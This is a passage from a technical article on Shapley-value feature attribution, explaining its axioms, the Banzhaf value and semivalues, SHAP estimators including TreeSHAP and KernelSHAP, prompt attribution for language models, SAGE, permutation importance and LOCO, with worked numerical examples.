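The uniqueness proof applies the axioms to games other than the one being studied, and a reader might object that only that game matters. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, partly answered this objection by proving that it is enough to impose the axioms on games built by adding and subtracting that one game's subgames, which are the game restricted to some of its players.

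### What each axiom does in the example

Each axiom explains part of the result. The shares add up to 50 because of efficiency, and player 3 gets nothing because of the null-player axiom. Symmetry splits the surplus of 20 in half, and additivity means that each of the other players gets their own earnings plus half of the surplus.

Other rules show what happens without each axiom. Every alternative in this table breaks exactly one of the four:

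| Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Broken axiom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 20 | 30 | 0 | none |
| What the group would lose without the player | 30 | 40 | 0 | efficiency |
| Contributions in the fixed order 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 40 | 0 | symmetry |
| Equal shares for everyone | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | null player |
| Equal shares for everyone except null players | 25 | 25 | 0 | additivity |

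The last rule gives player 1 a total of 20 if the players divide the three pieces of the game separately, but 25 if they divide everything at once.

### Young's theorem

H. Peyton Young's *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (1985) proves that the Shapley value is also the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity replaces additivity and the null-player axiom. It requires that a player's share not fall if the game changes so that the player's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same.

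Young had in mind problems such as cost allocation, where the underlying amounts change over time. If a partner's share could fall after she contributed more, she would have a reason to contribute less. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, cites an example in which the nucleolus, a well-known alternative to the Shapley value, fails even a weaker version of monotonicity. In that example, the total to be divided grows and every smaller coalition earns the same as before, but somebody's share falls.

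The theorem needs only one consequence of monotonicity, which economists call marginality: if a player makes the same marginal contributions in two games, the player gets the same share in both. Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, proves the theorem by linking a game to others in which more and more players are interchangeable. His method solves the example in three steps:

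1. Player 3 contributes nothing to any coalition, just as in a game where every coalition earns zero. In that game, symmetry and efficiency give everybody zero. By marginality, player 3 also gets zero in the example.
2. Consider a new game $w$ with $w(1) = w(2) = 10$, $w(3) = 0$, $w(12) = 40$, $w(13) = w(23) = 10$ and $w(123) = 40$. Player 3 again contributes nothing and gets zero. Players 1 and 2 are interchangeable, so they get 20 each.
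3. Player 1 contributes 10 to the empty coalition, 30 to player 2, 10 to player 3 and 30 to both, in $w$ and in the original game alike. Player 1 must therefore get 20 in the original game as well. Efficiency leaves 30 for player 2.

None of the steps uses additivity, which follows from the other conditions. Serrano calls the two theorems "dual" because Shapley assumed additivity and derived a rule based on marginal contributions, whereas Young assumed that only marginal contributions matter and derived additivity.

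Young's axioms also uniquely determine the Shapley value for some types of game where Shapley's do not. Pintér gives the example of strictly monotone games, in which a coalition always earns more when a player joins. No player in such a game is a null player, so the null-player axiom has no effect and equal shares satisfy all four of Shapley's axioms. Equal shares violate marginality, because a player's share would rise with the total even if their own contributions stayed the same.

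*ESENSC* (2026) reviews another set of axioms, which keeps efficiency and the null-player axiom but replaces symmetry and additivity with a condition on pairs of players. Under this condition, if two players' contributions differ by the same amount in two games, their shares must also differ by the same amount in both.

### What dropping efficiency admits

Without efficiency, the axioms no longer fix the scale, so doubling every player's Shapley value would still satisfy the other three. Game theorists usually add two conditions to rule this out. A player who contributes the same amount to every coalition must get exactly that amount, and a player whose contributions are never negative must not get a negative share. The remaining rules, called semivalues, average a player's marginal contributions using weights that depend only on coalition size. In *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic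 Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe semivalues as relaxations of Shapley's axioms.

The best-known alternative is the Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power. It gives every coalition the same weight:

$$\beta_i(v) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}}\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, as *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) explains. When one of three players is being valued, the other two can form one coalition of size 0, two of size 1 and one of size 2. The Shapley value gives each size a weight of 1/3, while the Banzhaf value gives them weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. As the number of players grows, the Banzhaf weights concentrate increasingly on coalitions of about half the players.

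Both rules can be described by a random experiment in which every other player joins independently with probability $t$ before player $i$ arrives. Setting $t$ to one half gives the Banzhaf value, and drawing $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1 gives the Shapley value. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) represents every semivalue by a probability distribution for $t$, and only the uniform distribution gives a value that satisfies efficiency.

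In the running example, the Banzhaf shares are also 20, 30 and 0, because the only surplus comes from a pair. The two rules differ when more players have to cooperate. In a unanimity game with $a$ members, the Banzhaf shares sum to $a/2^{a-1}$, according to *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026). That is 1 for a pair but only 3/4 for a trio. If three players earn 60 only when all of them take part, each gets 15 and 15 is left over. The shares can also sum to more than the players earn. If any two of three players can earn 1 and the third adds nothing, each Banzhaf share is 1/2 and the sum is 1.5.

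Scaling the Banzhaf shares to the right total would restore efficiency but break additivity, because the scaling factor differs from game to game. Shapley's theorem implies that the scaled shares must violate at least one of the four axioms, since only the Shapley value satisfies all four.

The Banzhaf value has a property that the Shapley value lacks, which *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) calls 2-efficiency. When two players merge into one, the merged player gets the sum of their previous shares. If two of the three players who earn 60 merge, their combined Banzhaf value stays at $15 + 15 = 30$, while their combined Shapley value falls from 40 to 30.

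Efficiency matters most when there is an actual total to divide. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* notes that people who want only a ranking often consider efficiency redundant, and cites experiments from 2022 and 2023 in which other semivalues often did better than the Shapley value in practical tasks.

### The case for stated axioms

Supporters of the axiomatic approach argue that stating the axioms makes disagreement productive, though they don't claim that everyone must accept them. Sarpong and Commey write that when two attribution methods disagree, asking which is correct usually means asking which axioms one prefers. No experiment can settle that question, but people can discuss it as a modelling decision. Whether a method satisfies an axiom can be proved or disproved mathematically, so the answer doesn't change with the dataset.

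Suppose player 2 complains about getting only half of the surplus. She earns twice as much as player 1 when they work alone, so she wants two thirds of it, which would give her 33.3 and player 1 only 16.7. To defend this split, she has to reject additivity. She can accept symmetry, because she and player 1 are not interchangeable in the game as a whole. They become interchangeable only once additivity is used to separate the surplus from what each earns alone. She could cite Serrano, who considers additivity the axiom with the least normative content, a mathematical property that keeps the calculation simple.

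Player 1 can reply using Young's theorem. In the game $w$, both players earn 10 alone, so player 2's rule would split the surplus equally and give player 1 a share of 20. Player 1 makes the same contributions in the original game but would get only 16.7, because player 2 earns more alone. The players therefore disagree about whether one partner's share should depend on what the other can earn without them.

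This argument is harder to have about a score defined only by a procedure. Permutation importance can give one feature a higher score than the model's whole improvement over predicting the mean, as in the four-sample example. A user may find that excessive, but the score violates no requirement stated with the procedure. Critics of Shapley-based importance reply that requirements suited to sharing money may not suit features.

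Shapley's theorem also takes the value function as given. He assumes that such a function represents the game adequately, which is plausible for partners who know what each group of them could earn. But a model trained on twelve features has no natural prediction for an applicant when only five are known, so the analyst has to define one before dividing credit among the features.

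## Shapley values for single predictions and for whole datasets

When a lender knows only some of an applicant's features, the usual way to define the model's prediction is to hold those features at the applicant's values and average the model's output over possible values of the others. For a sample $x$, this gives the value function

$$v_x(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\big],$$

where $x_S$ holds the known values and $X_{\bar{S}}$ stands for the missing features. The missing values can come from their marginal distribution or from their conditional distribution given the known values. These are the same when the features are independent, as they are in the worked examples below.

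The features are now players in a game. The value is the model's average prediction when no features are known, and the model's actual prediction for this sample when all of them are known. The Shapley values of this game are the sample's SHAP values. By the efficiency axiom, they add up to the actual prediction minus the average prediction.

### One applicant's prediction

Suppose a lender's model uses only income and the number of open bank accounts. Half of the applicants have a low income, half have many accounts, and the two features are independent. The model predicts these probabilities of default:

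| | Few accounts | Many accounts |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Low income | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The average prediction is 0.25, and the prediction for an applicant with a low income and many accounts is 0.6. If only her income is known, the expected prediction is the average of 0.2 and 0.6, which is 0.4. If only her number of accounts is known, it is the average of 0.1 and 0.6, which is 0.35. Income therefore contributes 0.15 when it is added first and 0.25 when it is added second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.20. The number of accounts contributes 0.10 when added first and 0.20 when added second, so its SHAP value is 0.15. The two SHAP values sum to 0.35, the difference between her prediction and the average prediction.

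An applicant with a high income and many accounts has a predicted probability of 0.1, and it would still be 0.1 with few accounts. The number of accounts nevertheless gets a SHAP value of 0.05, because it raises the expected prediction from 0.25 to 0.35 when income is unknown. A feature can thus have a positive SHAP value even when changing that feature alone would not change the prediction.

### From regression to SHAP

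Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin applied the Shapley value to linear regression in 2001 to measure feature importance when the features are strongly correlated. They handled missing features by fitting a separate model to every subset, which takes 4,096 models for 12 features. Covert and colleagues classify this as a global measure because it divides a linear model's predictive power among its features.

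In papers from 2010 and 2014, Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko explained single predictions of any model without retraining it. They filled in the missing features with values from the training data and sampled the coalitions. Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick independently proposed a nearly identical sampling method in 2016.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, grouped these methods with three others that had no stated link to game theory, including LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the complicated model's outputs near the sample. All six methods describe a prediction as a starting value plus one number for each feature that is present. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only ones in this class that meet three requirements: the starting value and feature numbers add up to the prediction,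 missing features get zero, and the numbers satisfy Young's strong monotonicity, which they renamed consistency. They called these scores SHAP values, short for Shapley additive explanations.

They also asked people to divide credit in two small problems. In one, a patient's sickness score was 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1, the average of the 5 points it adds if counted first and the 3 it takes away if counted second. In the other, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the group earned a dollar for each of the top scorer's correct answers. Their Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Participants' answers were much closer to the Shapley values than to the scores from competing methods. But the problems were simple enough to work out by hand, so the result is weak evidence about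 whether people understand SHAP values for a large model.

### Additive models

For a linear model $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$ with independent features, the value of a coalition is

$$v_x(S) = b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} w_j\,\mathbb{E}[X_j].$$

When feature $j$ joins, only its own term changes, from $w_j\,\mathbb{E}[X_j]$ to $w_j x_j$. The change is the same for every coalition, so the average over joining orders is simply

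$$\phi_j = w_j\big(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j]\big).$$

Suppose each extra $1,000 of income lowers the predicted probability of default by 0.002 and the average income is $50,000. An applicant who earns $80,000 has a SHAP value of −0.06 for income. An applicant who earns the average has a SHAP value of zero for income, however large the coefficient.

Lundberg and Lee give the intercept $b$ as the starting value in their version of this result, but the starting value and the SHAP values add up to the prediction only if the starting value is the mean prediction. The same argument works for curved effects. If the model is a sum of functions $g_j(x_j)$, one per feature, then the SHAP value of feature $j$ is $g_j(x_j)$ minus the average of $g_j$ over the data.

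### Sampling the joining orders

Other models have no such shortcut. A model with $d$ features has $2^d$ coalitions, and each coalition's value is an average over many rows of data. With 20 features and 100 rows, computing exact Shapley values for one prediction would take about 105 million model runs.

The simplest remedy is to sample joining orders:

1. Draw a random order of the features and a random row from the data.
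2. Run the model on that row.
3. Replace the row's values with the applicant's, one feature at a time in the chosen order, and run the model after each replacement.
4. Credit each change in the prediction to the feature just replaced.
5. Repeat with new orders and rows, and average each feature's credits.

With 20 features, each pass takes 21 runs of the model and gives one contribution for every feature. Averaging a feature's contributions across passes gives an unbiased estimate of its SHAP value under marginal replacement. Halving the typical error of this estimate takes four times as many passes.

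### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee's alternative, KernelSHAP, uses the fact that Shapley values are the solution to a regression problem. (A group of econometricians led by Abraham Charnes had published an equivalent result in 1988.) Each coalition is one observation, its value is the outcome, and the explanatory variables record which features are present. The Shapley values minimise

$$\sum_{0<|S|<d} \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}\Big(v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Big)^2$$

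subject to the condition that they sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.

For the applicant with a low income and many accounts, income alone raises the expected prediction by 0.15 and accounts alone raise it by 0.10, but the two scores must sum to 0.35. The regression finds the two scores closest to 0.15 and 0.10 that have this sum. Since 0.15 and 0.10 fall short of 0.35 by 0.10, it adds half of that to each, which gives 0.20 and 0.15 as before.

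The weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions. With ten features, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. KernelSHAP evaluates only a random sample of coalitions and fits the regression to them, so each evaluation helps estimate every feature's score. In the 2017 tests on two decision trees, it reached the same accuracy with fewer model runs than sampling feature orders did.

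### Exact values for trees

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, a fast, exact method for computing Shapley values for decision trees. A tree splits samples by a series of tests, such as whether income is below $40,000, until each sample reaches a leaf that holds a prediction. The value of one coalition comes from tracing the sample down from the top of the tree. If a test involves a known feature, the trace follows the sample's branch. If it involves a missing feature, the trace follows both branches and weights each by the share of training samples that went that way.

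Doing this separately for each coalition would still take $2^d$ passes through the tree. TreeSHAP makes one pass and tracks the proportion of coalitions of each size that would reach each branch. According to Sarpong and Commey, the work for one prediction grows as $TLD^2$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the largest number of leaves in a tree and $D$ the greatest depth. For 100 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of 5, $TLD^2$ is 80,000, regardless of the number of features in the dataset. TreeSHAP can handle models with many trees because SHAP values are additive. If a model's prediction is the sum of its trees' predictions, each feature's SHAP value for the model is the sum of its SHAP values for the trees.

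Recent work has made these calculations faster. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) reports a median speed-up of 3.84 times over TreeSHAP on CPUs across 12 models. On GPUs, *QuadraSHAP* (2026) was on average about five times as fast as the existing GPU version of TreeSHAP.

### Better estimates for other models

For models without a convenient structure, most recent gains come from choosing coalitions better or from approximating the game before sampling it. KernelSHAP originally drew coalitions in proportion to their regression weights. *PolySHAP* (2026) recommends a later scheme that gives each coalition size the same chance of being drawn and has a proven error bound. *PolySHAP* also adds interactions between features to the regression.

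Practitioners had also noticed that estimates improve when every sampled coalition is paired with its complement, the set of all the other features. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain why in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. Suppose every coalition in a game has the same value as its complement. If feature $i$ adds 3 by joining $S$, it must subtract 3 by joining the set of all features other than $i$ and those in $S$. These two contributions have the same weight in the Shapley value, so they cancel, and every feature's share is zero. Any game is the sum of a part like this and a part whose value changes sign between a coalition and its complement. Only the sign-changing part affects the Shapley values, and sampling in pairs lets the regression fit it separately.

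Their estimator, OddSHAP, fits only that part. They compared 11 estimators on eight datasets, using about 100 evaluations per feature. OddSHAP had the best average rank and the lowest error on all four datasets with 60 or more features. On a crime dataset with 101 features, its mean squared error was about a twentieth of the error from sampling feature orders. On each of the four datasets with fewer than 60 features, some other method beat it.

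*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* trains decision trees to predict the values of coalitions, computes the trees' Shapley values exactly, and uses sampling only to estimate the Shapley values of the trees' errors. By additivity, the sum of the two sets of values is correct on average, provided that each correction uses coalitions the trees were not trained on. The method's estimation error was up to 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's. With few evaluations, the trees had too little training data, and KernelSHAP was more accurate.

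Liu and colleagues show that many of these estimators have the same formula for the main part of their error. This part depends on how they draw coalitions and on how well a simpler function approximates the game. Liu and colleagues choose both for their own estimator to make that error small, and it was more accurate than existing methods for the same number of evaluations.

### When the features are the words of a prompt

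The problem is much larger for language models, because every word or piece of a word in a prompt can be a feature. A mask symbol usually replaces each missing word. The value of a coalition can be the model's score for one class, or the probability that the model produces its original answer from the masked prompt.

Grouping words reduces the number of coalitions to evaluate. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) gives the example of combining 200 tokens into 8 meaningful segments, which cuts the number from $2^{200}$ to 256. A language model can also answer the same prompt differently each time, so a coalition may have no single value. *llmSHAP* (2025) stores the first output for each coalition and reuses it, so that Shapley's axioms apply. A second run with new outputs could still give different scores.

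A score for each word also misses meanings that depend on combinations. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give positive credit to both "never" and "fails", although the positive meaning comes from the pair. SPEX looks for such interactions in prompts of up to about 1,000 features. It assumes only a few combinations of words have much effect, and it chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. From the pattern of changes in the model's output, it then identifies the important combinations without searching through all of them.

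Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP values showed that the two occurrences of "trolley" contributed most to the wrong answer. SPEX found that these occurrences had a combined effect with "pulling" and "lever", which fits the explanation that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

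SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for a prompt with 100 features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) noticed in *ProxySPEX* that when a large combination of words matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. Decision trees learn this pattern well, so ProxySPEX masks words at random, trains trees to predict the language model's outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees. It matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the runs, but was only three to five times faster overall.

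Butler and colleagues measured an explanation's accuracy by how well it predicted the model's output under new random masks. ProxySPEX did about 15% to 25% better than LASSO, a form of linear regression that gives each word one score. They left out SHAP because earlier tests had found it less accurate than always guessing the average output. Testing on random masks puts SHAP at a disadvantage because these masks remove about half of the words, and the Shapley regression gives coalitions of that size the least weight.

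SPEX can fail when many combinations matter at once. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) describes SPEX as easy to apply to other models because it needs only their outputs, but notes that tests so far cover only a handful of datasets.

### Mean absolute SHAP

Mean absolute SHAP is the average size of a feature's SHAP values over a dataset:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\phi_j(x_i)\big|.$$

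SHAP values are averaged by size, ignoring their signs, because positive and negative values can cancel. In the lending example, income has SHAP values of 0.20 and 0.10 for the two kinds of low-income applicant and −0.20 and −0.10 for the two kinds of high-income applicant. These values average to zero, but their average size is 0.15, compared with 0.10 for the number of accounts. The scores are in the same units as the prediction, so income moves the predicted probability of default by 15 percentage points on average.

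Because the formula doesn't contain the outcome $y$, the score doesn't measure whether the model's use of a feature improves its predictions. In the earlier dataset with $x = 1, 2, 3, 4$ and outcomes of $2x$, a model that computes $2x$ has SHAP values of −3, −1, 1 and 3, so the mean absolute SHAP is 2. A model with the direction backwards, $10 - 2x$, has the same four values in reverse order, so its score is also 2. Permutation importance is 10 for the correct model and −10 for the backwards one.

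Mean absolute SHAP also depends on how the software treats missing features. In *A Model Explanation Framework Aligning Shapley Contributions and Permutation Feature Importance*, Wang, Mao and colleagues trained a model on 1,470 records to predict which employees would leave. Satisfaction with the work environment ranked second of 52 features by permutation importance. By mean absolute SHAP, it ranked third when missing values came from a background dataset, but 27th under the default tree setting, which weights branches by their training samples. Wang and colleagues recommended the background setting because it agreed better with the permutation ranking, which they assumed was correct. Because of that assumption, the experiment doesn't establish which ranking is right.

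### SAGE

SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, divides up the model's accuracy instead of its predictions. Covert and colleagues define the model's prediction from a coalition as $f_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. The value of the coalition is how much these predictions reduce the average loss, compared with giving everybody the mean prediction:

$$v_f(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f_\emptyset)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f_S(X_S))\big].$$

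The SAGE values are the Shapley values of this game, so they add up to the model's whole improvement over the mean prediction.

Suppose the lender's model predicts the true default rate for every group of applicants, including 60% for those with a low income and many accounts. Under squared error, income alone reduces the loss by 0.0225, the number of accounts alone reduces it by 0.0100, and the two together reduce it by 0.0425. Income contributes 0.0225 if added first and 0.0325 if added second, so its SAGE value is the average, 0.0275. The SAGE value of the number of accounts is the remaining 0.0150.

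SAGE also has a local version. For one sample with features $x$ and outcome $y$, define the game

$$v_{x,y}(S) = L(y, f_\emptyset) - L(y, f_S(x_S)).$$

The SAGE game is the average of these games over all samples. Because Shapley values are additive, the Shapley values of an average game are the averages of the Shapley values:

$$\phi_j(v_f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi_j(v_{X,Y})\big].$$

In the four-sample dataset, a model that computes $2x$ reduces the squared error by 9, 1, 1 and 9 compared with predicting 5 each time. The average reduction, 5, is the SAGE value of $x$. For the backwards model, the SAGE value is −15 because the loss rises from 5 to 20.

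### The link to information

If the model is the best possible one, SAGE values also describe the data. Suppose the loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities, and the model outputs the true probability of each class. The value of a coalition is then the mutual information $I(Y; X_S)$, which measures how much knowing those features reduces uncertainty about the outcome. A feature's SAGE value is

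$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{j\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} I(Y; X_j \mid X_S),$$

the average amount of new information that the feature adds when it joins. This is never negative.

In the earlier example of two fair coins, whichever coin joins first adds no information, and the other adds one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equal odds. Averaged over the two orders, each coin has a SAGE value of half a bit.

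The link holds only if missing values come from the conditional distribution. Covert and colleagues' software draws them from the marginal distribution because that is much easier, and they acknowledge that the resulting scores reflect the model's workings more and the information in the data less.

### Where permutation importance fits

Covert and colleagues compare SAGE with older methods by asking how well a list of scores can stand in for the value of every coalition. They call a method an additive importance measure if the sum

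$$u(S) = \phi_0 + \sum_{j \in S}\phi_j$$

approximates the predictive power of the features in $S$, at least for some coalitions.

Permutation importance and LOCO are accurate, if at all, only for coalitions missing at most one feature. Methods that use one feature at a time, such as the squared correlation between a feature and the outcome, are at the opposite extreme, where at most one feature is present. SAGE fits the sum of the features' scores to coalitions of every size, with the same weights as KernelSHAP.

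In the coin example, removing one coin at a time makes each appear to be worth the full bit, so the scores sum to twice the information available. Testing each coin alone makes both appear to be worth nothing. Duplicated features cause the opposite errors. Removing one of two identical columns does not worsen a refitted model's performance, so both get a score of zero, while single-feature methods give both full credit.

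Permutation importance only approximates the increase in loss from withholding one feature while keeping the others. SAGE averages the predictions over possible values of the missing feature and then computes the loss, whereas shuffling computes the loss for each substituted value and then averages the losses. This is why shuffling $x$ in the four-sample dataset gives 10 and withholding it gives 5. In the lending example, permutation importance is 0.065 for income and 0.040 for the number of accounts. Each is twice the increase in loss from withholding that feature, and their sum is about two and a half times the model's total improvement of 0.0425.

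### How SAGE performed

In 2020 Covert and colleagues tested whether these sums predict what features can do in practice. For each of five datasets, they drew 1,500 or 5,000 random subsets of features and trained a new model on each subset. They then measured the correlation between the new models' performance and the total score of the features in the subset:

| Dataset | Features | SAGE | Permutation | One feature at a time | LOCO |
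|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 16 | 0.9937 | 0.9918 | 0.9666 | 0.9779 |
| Bike rentals | 12 | 0.9815 | 0.9798 | 0.9587 | 0.9651 |
| Credit quality | 20 | 0.9565 | 0.9571 | 0.9542 | 0.2621 |
| Breast cancer | 50 | 0.8611 | 0.8581 | 0.8718 | −0.0371 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 0.4868 | 0.4855 | 0.4865 | −0.4536 |

SAGE beat shuffling on four of the five datasets, but by at most 0.003, and shuffling was slightly better on the fifth, credit quality. The test may also be too easy to reveal differences between good methods, because larger subsets tend to produce both better models and higher total scores. LOCO did badly on the datasets with many features. Removing one of 784 pixels hardly affects a retrained model, so the scores were mostly noise.

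The gap was wider in a different test on the digits, where the new models used only the highest-scoring pixels. SAGE was the best method for choosing pixels that kept accuracy high. It also helped find faulty data. When Covert and colleagues shifted the month by one in the bank's test data, the month's SAGE value fell well below its usual level.

SAGE's largest measured advantage was in computation. Averaging the Shapley values of each sample's loss gives the same scores but requires an accurate estimate for every sample. SAGE instead draws a new sample for each order in which it adds the features, so the errors for individual samples average out. It needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer runs of the model, roughly in line with the number of samples in the dataset. Covert and colleagues note that less precise local estimates would narrow this gap. The estimators from 2025 and 2026 work with any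 value function, so in principle they can also speed up SAGE.

### An overfitted model

Mean absolute SHAP and the loss-based scores differ most when a model has learned noise. Suppose customers' monthly spending is $10 above average if their income is high and $10 below if it is low, plus or minus a random $20. A model learns the effect of income correctly, but it also memorises the random amounts by customer number, like the earlier model that memorised whole outcomes. Its prediction for a new customer therefore includes another customer's random amount.

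With squared error as the loss, the scores are:

| Score | Income | Customer number |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP, either dataset | 1 | 2 |
| Permutation importance, training data | 2 | 8 |
| Permutation importance, held-out data | 2 | 0 |
| SAGE, training data | 1 | 4 |
| SAGE, held-out data | 1 | −4 |

Mean absolute SHAP ranks the customer number first, even on held-out data. This correctly describes the model, whose predictions vary more with the customer number than with income. An analyst who used the ranking to choose predictors of spending would pick the customer number, which is useless for that purpose, over income.

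Both scores that use held-out outcomes reveal the problem, but they give different numbers. Shuffling the customer number leaves the held-out error unchanged, whereas SAGE compares the model with one that averages over the customer number. The averaged model no longer adds or subtracts 2 at random, so its loss is lower by 4.

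## Importance as what a refitted model cannot recover

Permutation importance and SAGE withhold a feature from a model that is already trained, whereas LOCO trains a second model without the feature. LOCO measures the feature's importance by how much worse the second model predicts, so the measure excludes any predictive information that the other features can supply.

### Leave one covariate out

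*Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) introduced the name ("covariate" is a statistician's word for a feature). The usual procedure is:

1. Split the samples into training data and held-out data.
2. Train a model on all the features.
3. Delete feature $j$ and train a new model by the same method.
4. For each held-out sample, subtract the full model's loss from the new model's loss.
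5. Average these differences, restore the feature and move on to the next one.

Under squared error, the quantity that this procedure estimates is

$$\text{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \mu_{-j}(X_{-j}))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \mu(X))^2\big],$$

where $\mu(X)$ is the expected outcome given all the features and $\mu_{-j}(X_{-j})$ is the expected outcome given all except feature $j$. If the features explain 90% of the variance in bike rentals with temperature and 87% without it, the LOCO score of temperature is 3% of the variance.

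LOCO deletes the pregnancy column and refits the model on the remaining features. The full and refitted models predict for the same real patients, whereas shuffling the column made a model predict for impossible cases such as pregnant men.

Refitting requires an extra round of training for each feature, which *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on feature-importance software, calls a problem for datasets with many features and models that take a lot of computation to train. *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping* (2024) describes a shortcut that starts each new model from the full one and stops training early. In a 2024 simulation, this shortcut stayed accurate as the features became more correlated, while dropping the feature without refitting increasingly overstated its importance. *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch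 Sampling* (2026) describes another shortcut, which trains many small models on random subsets of the rows and columns. Averaging the small models that exclude a feature gives the model without it, with no further training.

### Two correlated features

Suppose the outcome is $2X_1 + X_2$ plus noise, where both features are normally distributed with variance 1 and have correlation $\rho$. If we drop $X_1$, a refitted model can use $X_2$ to predict part of it. The part that $X_2$ can't predict has variance $1-\rho^2$, so the LOCO scores are $4(1-\rho^2)$ for $X_1$ and $1-\rho^2$ for $X_2$.

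The table compares these with other scores for the best possible models. The Shapley values divide the total reduction in squared error, and decorrelated LOCO is a variant explained below.

| Score | $X_1$, $\rho=0$ | $X_2$, $\rho=0$ | $X_1$, $\rho=0.9$ | $X_2$, $\rho=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | 4 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 1 | 4.585 | 4.015 |
| Permutation importance | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
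| Decorrelated LOCO | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

LOCO's main weakness is that its scores can fail to show how much correlated features matter together. With a correlation of 0.9, the two features together reduce the squared error by 8.6, but their LOCO scores sum to only 0.95. Each score is correct, since either feature can largely replace the other, but an analyst who looked only at the scores might delete both. Deleting the two features as a group gives the full 8.6, but the analyst has to know which features to group. At a correlation of exactly 1, both individual scores would be zero.

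Supporters of Shapley values reply that averaging over coalitions avoids this. Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, point out that two collinear features that each predict the outcome score zero under earlier measures but get equal positive Shapley values. In the example, $X_1$ reduces the error by 8.41 if it joins first and by 0.76 if it joins second. Its LOCO importance is the second number, and its Shapley value is the average of the two.

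Which score is more useful depends on the decision. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) recommends the quantity LOCO estimates for deciding whether to collect an additional measurement, and Shapley values for dividing credit among correlated measurements of the same thing. A clinic deciding whether to stop one of two similar blood tests would want the LOCO score.

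### Verdinelli and Wasserman's case against Shapley values

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, argue that Shapley values take far more computation than LOCO and are harder to interpret, yet "have little to offer beyond LOCO". (Wasserman was also one of the statisticians who introduced LOCO.) Their starting point is that a Shapley value computed on squared error is a weighted average of LOCO scores, one for each submodel that the feature could join. They see several problems with averaging in this way:

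- Most submodels predict badly, and it isn't clear why a feature's importance should depend on models that nobody would use.
- The efficiency axiom makes the scores add up to a total, but there is little reason to expect importance to be additive, especially when features interact.
- The result is hard to interpret. A LOCO score of 0.76 means that the loss rises by 0.76 without the feature. The Shapley value of 4.585 doesn't correspond to deleting $X_1$ from any particular model.
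- Accurate estimates require a number of submodels proportional to the number of samples, which could mean thousands of refits.
- Correlation still distorts the scores.

Refitting takes less computation than the required number of submodels suggests. Williamson and Feng, who derived that number, note that many of the randomly drawn feature subsets repeat, which leaves far fewer distinct models to train. SAGE avoids refitting but has to fill in values for the missing features.

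Verdinelli and Wasserman accept that Shapley values share credit among correlated features but doubt that this solves the problem of correlation. If only one feature affects the outcome but $d$ features are perfectly correlated, each gets $1/d$ of the credit, so they all look unimportant when $d$ is large. Correlation can also give credit to a feature that the best prediction doesn't use. If the outcome in the example were $2X_1$ plus noise, $X_2$ would have a LOCO score of zero but a Shapley value of 1.62, out of a total of 4.

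Yasenov and Adams-Cohen discuss a similar proxy, which matters only because it is correlated with another feature, and conclude that giving it Shapley credit "is not an error". If $X_1$ were unavailable, $X_2$ would reduce the squared error by 3.24, and its Shapley value is half of that. The credit is misleading only if $X_1$ will always be available.

### Other axioms and decorrelated LOCO

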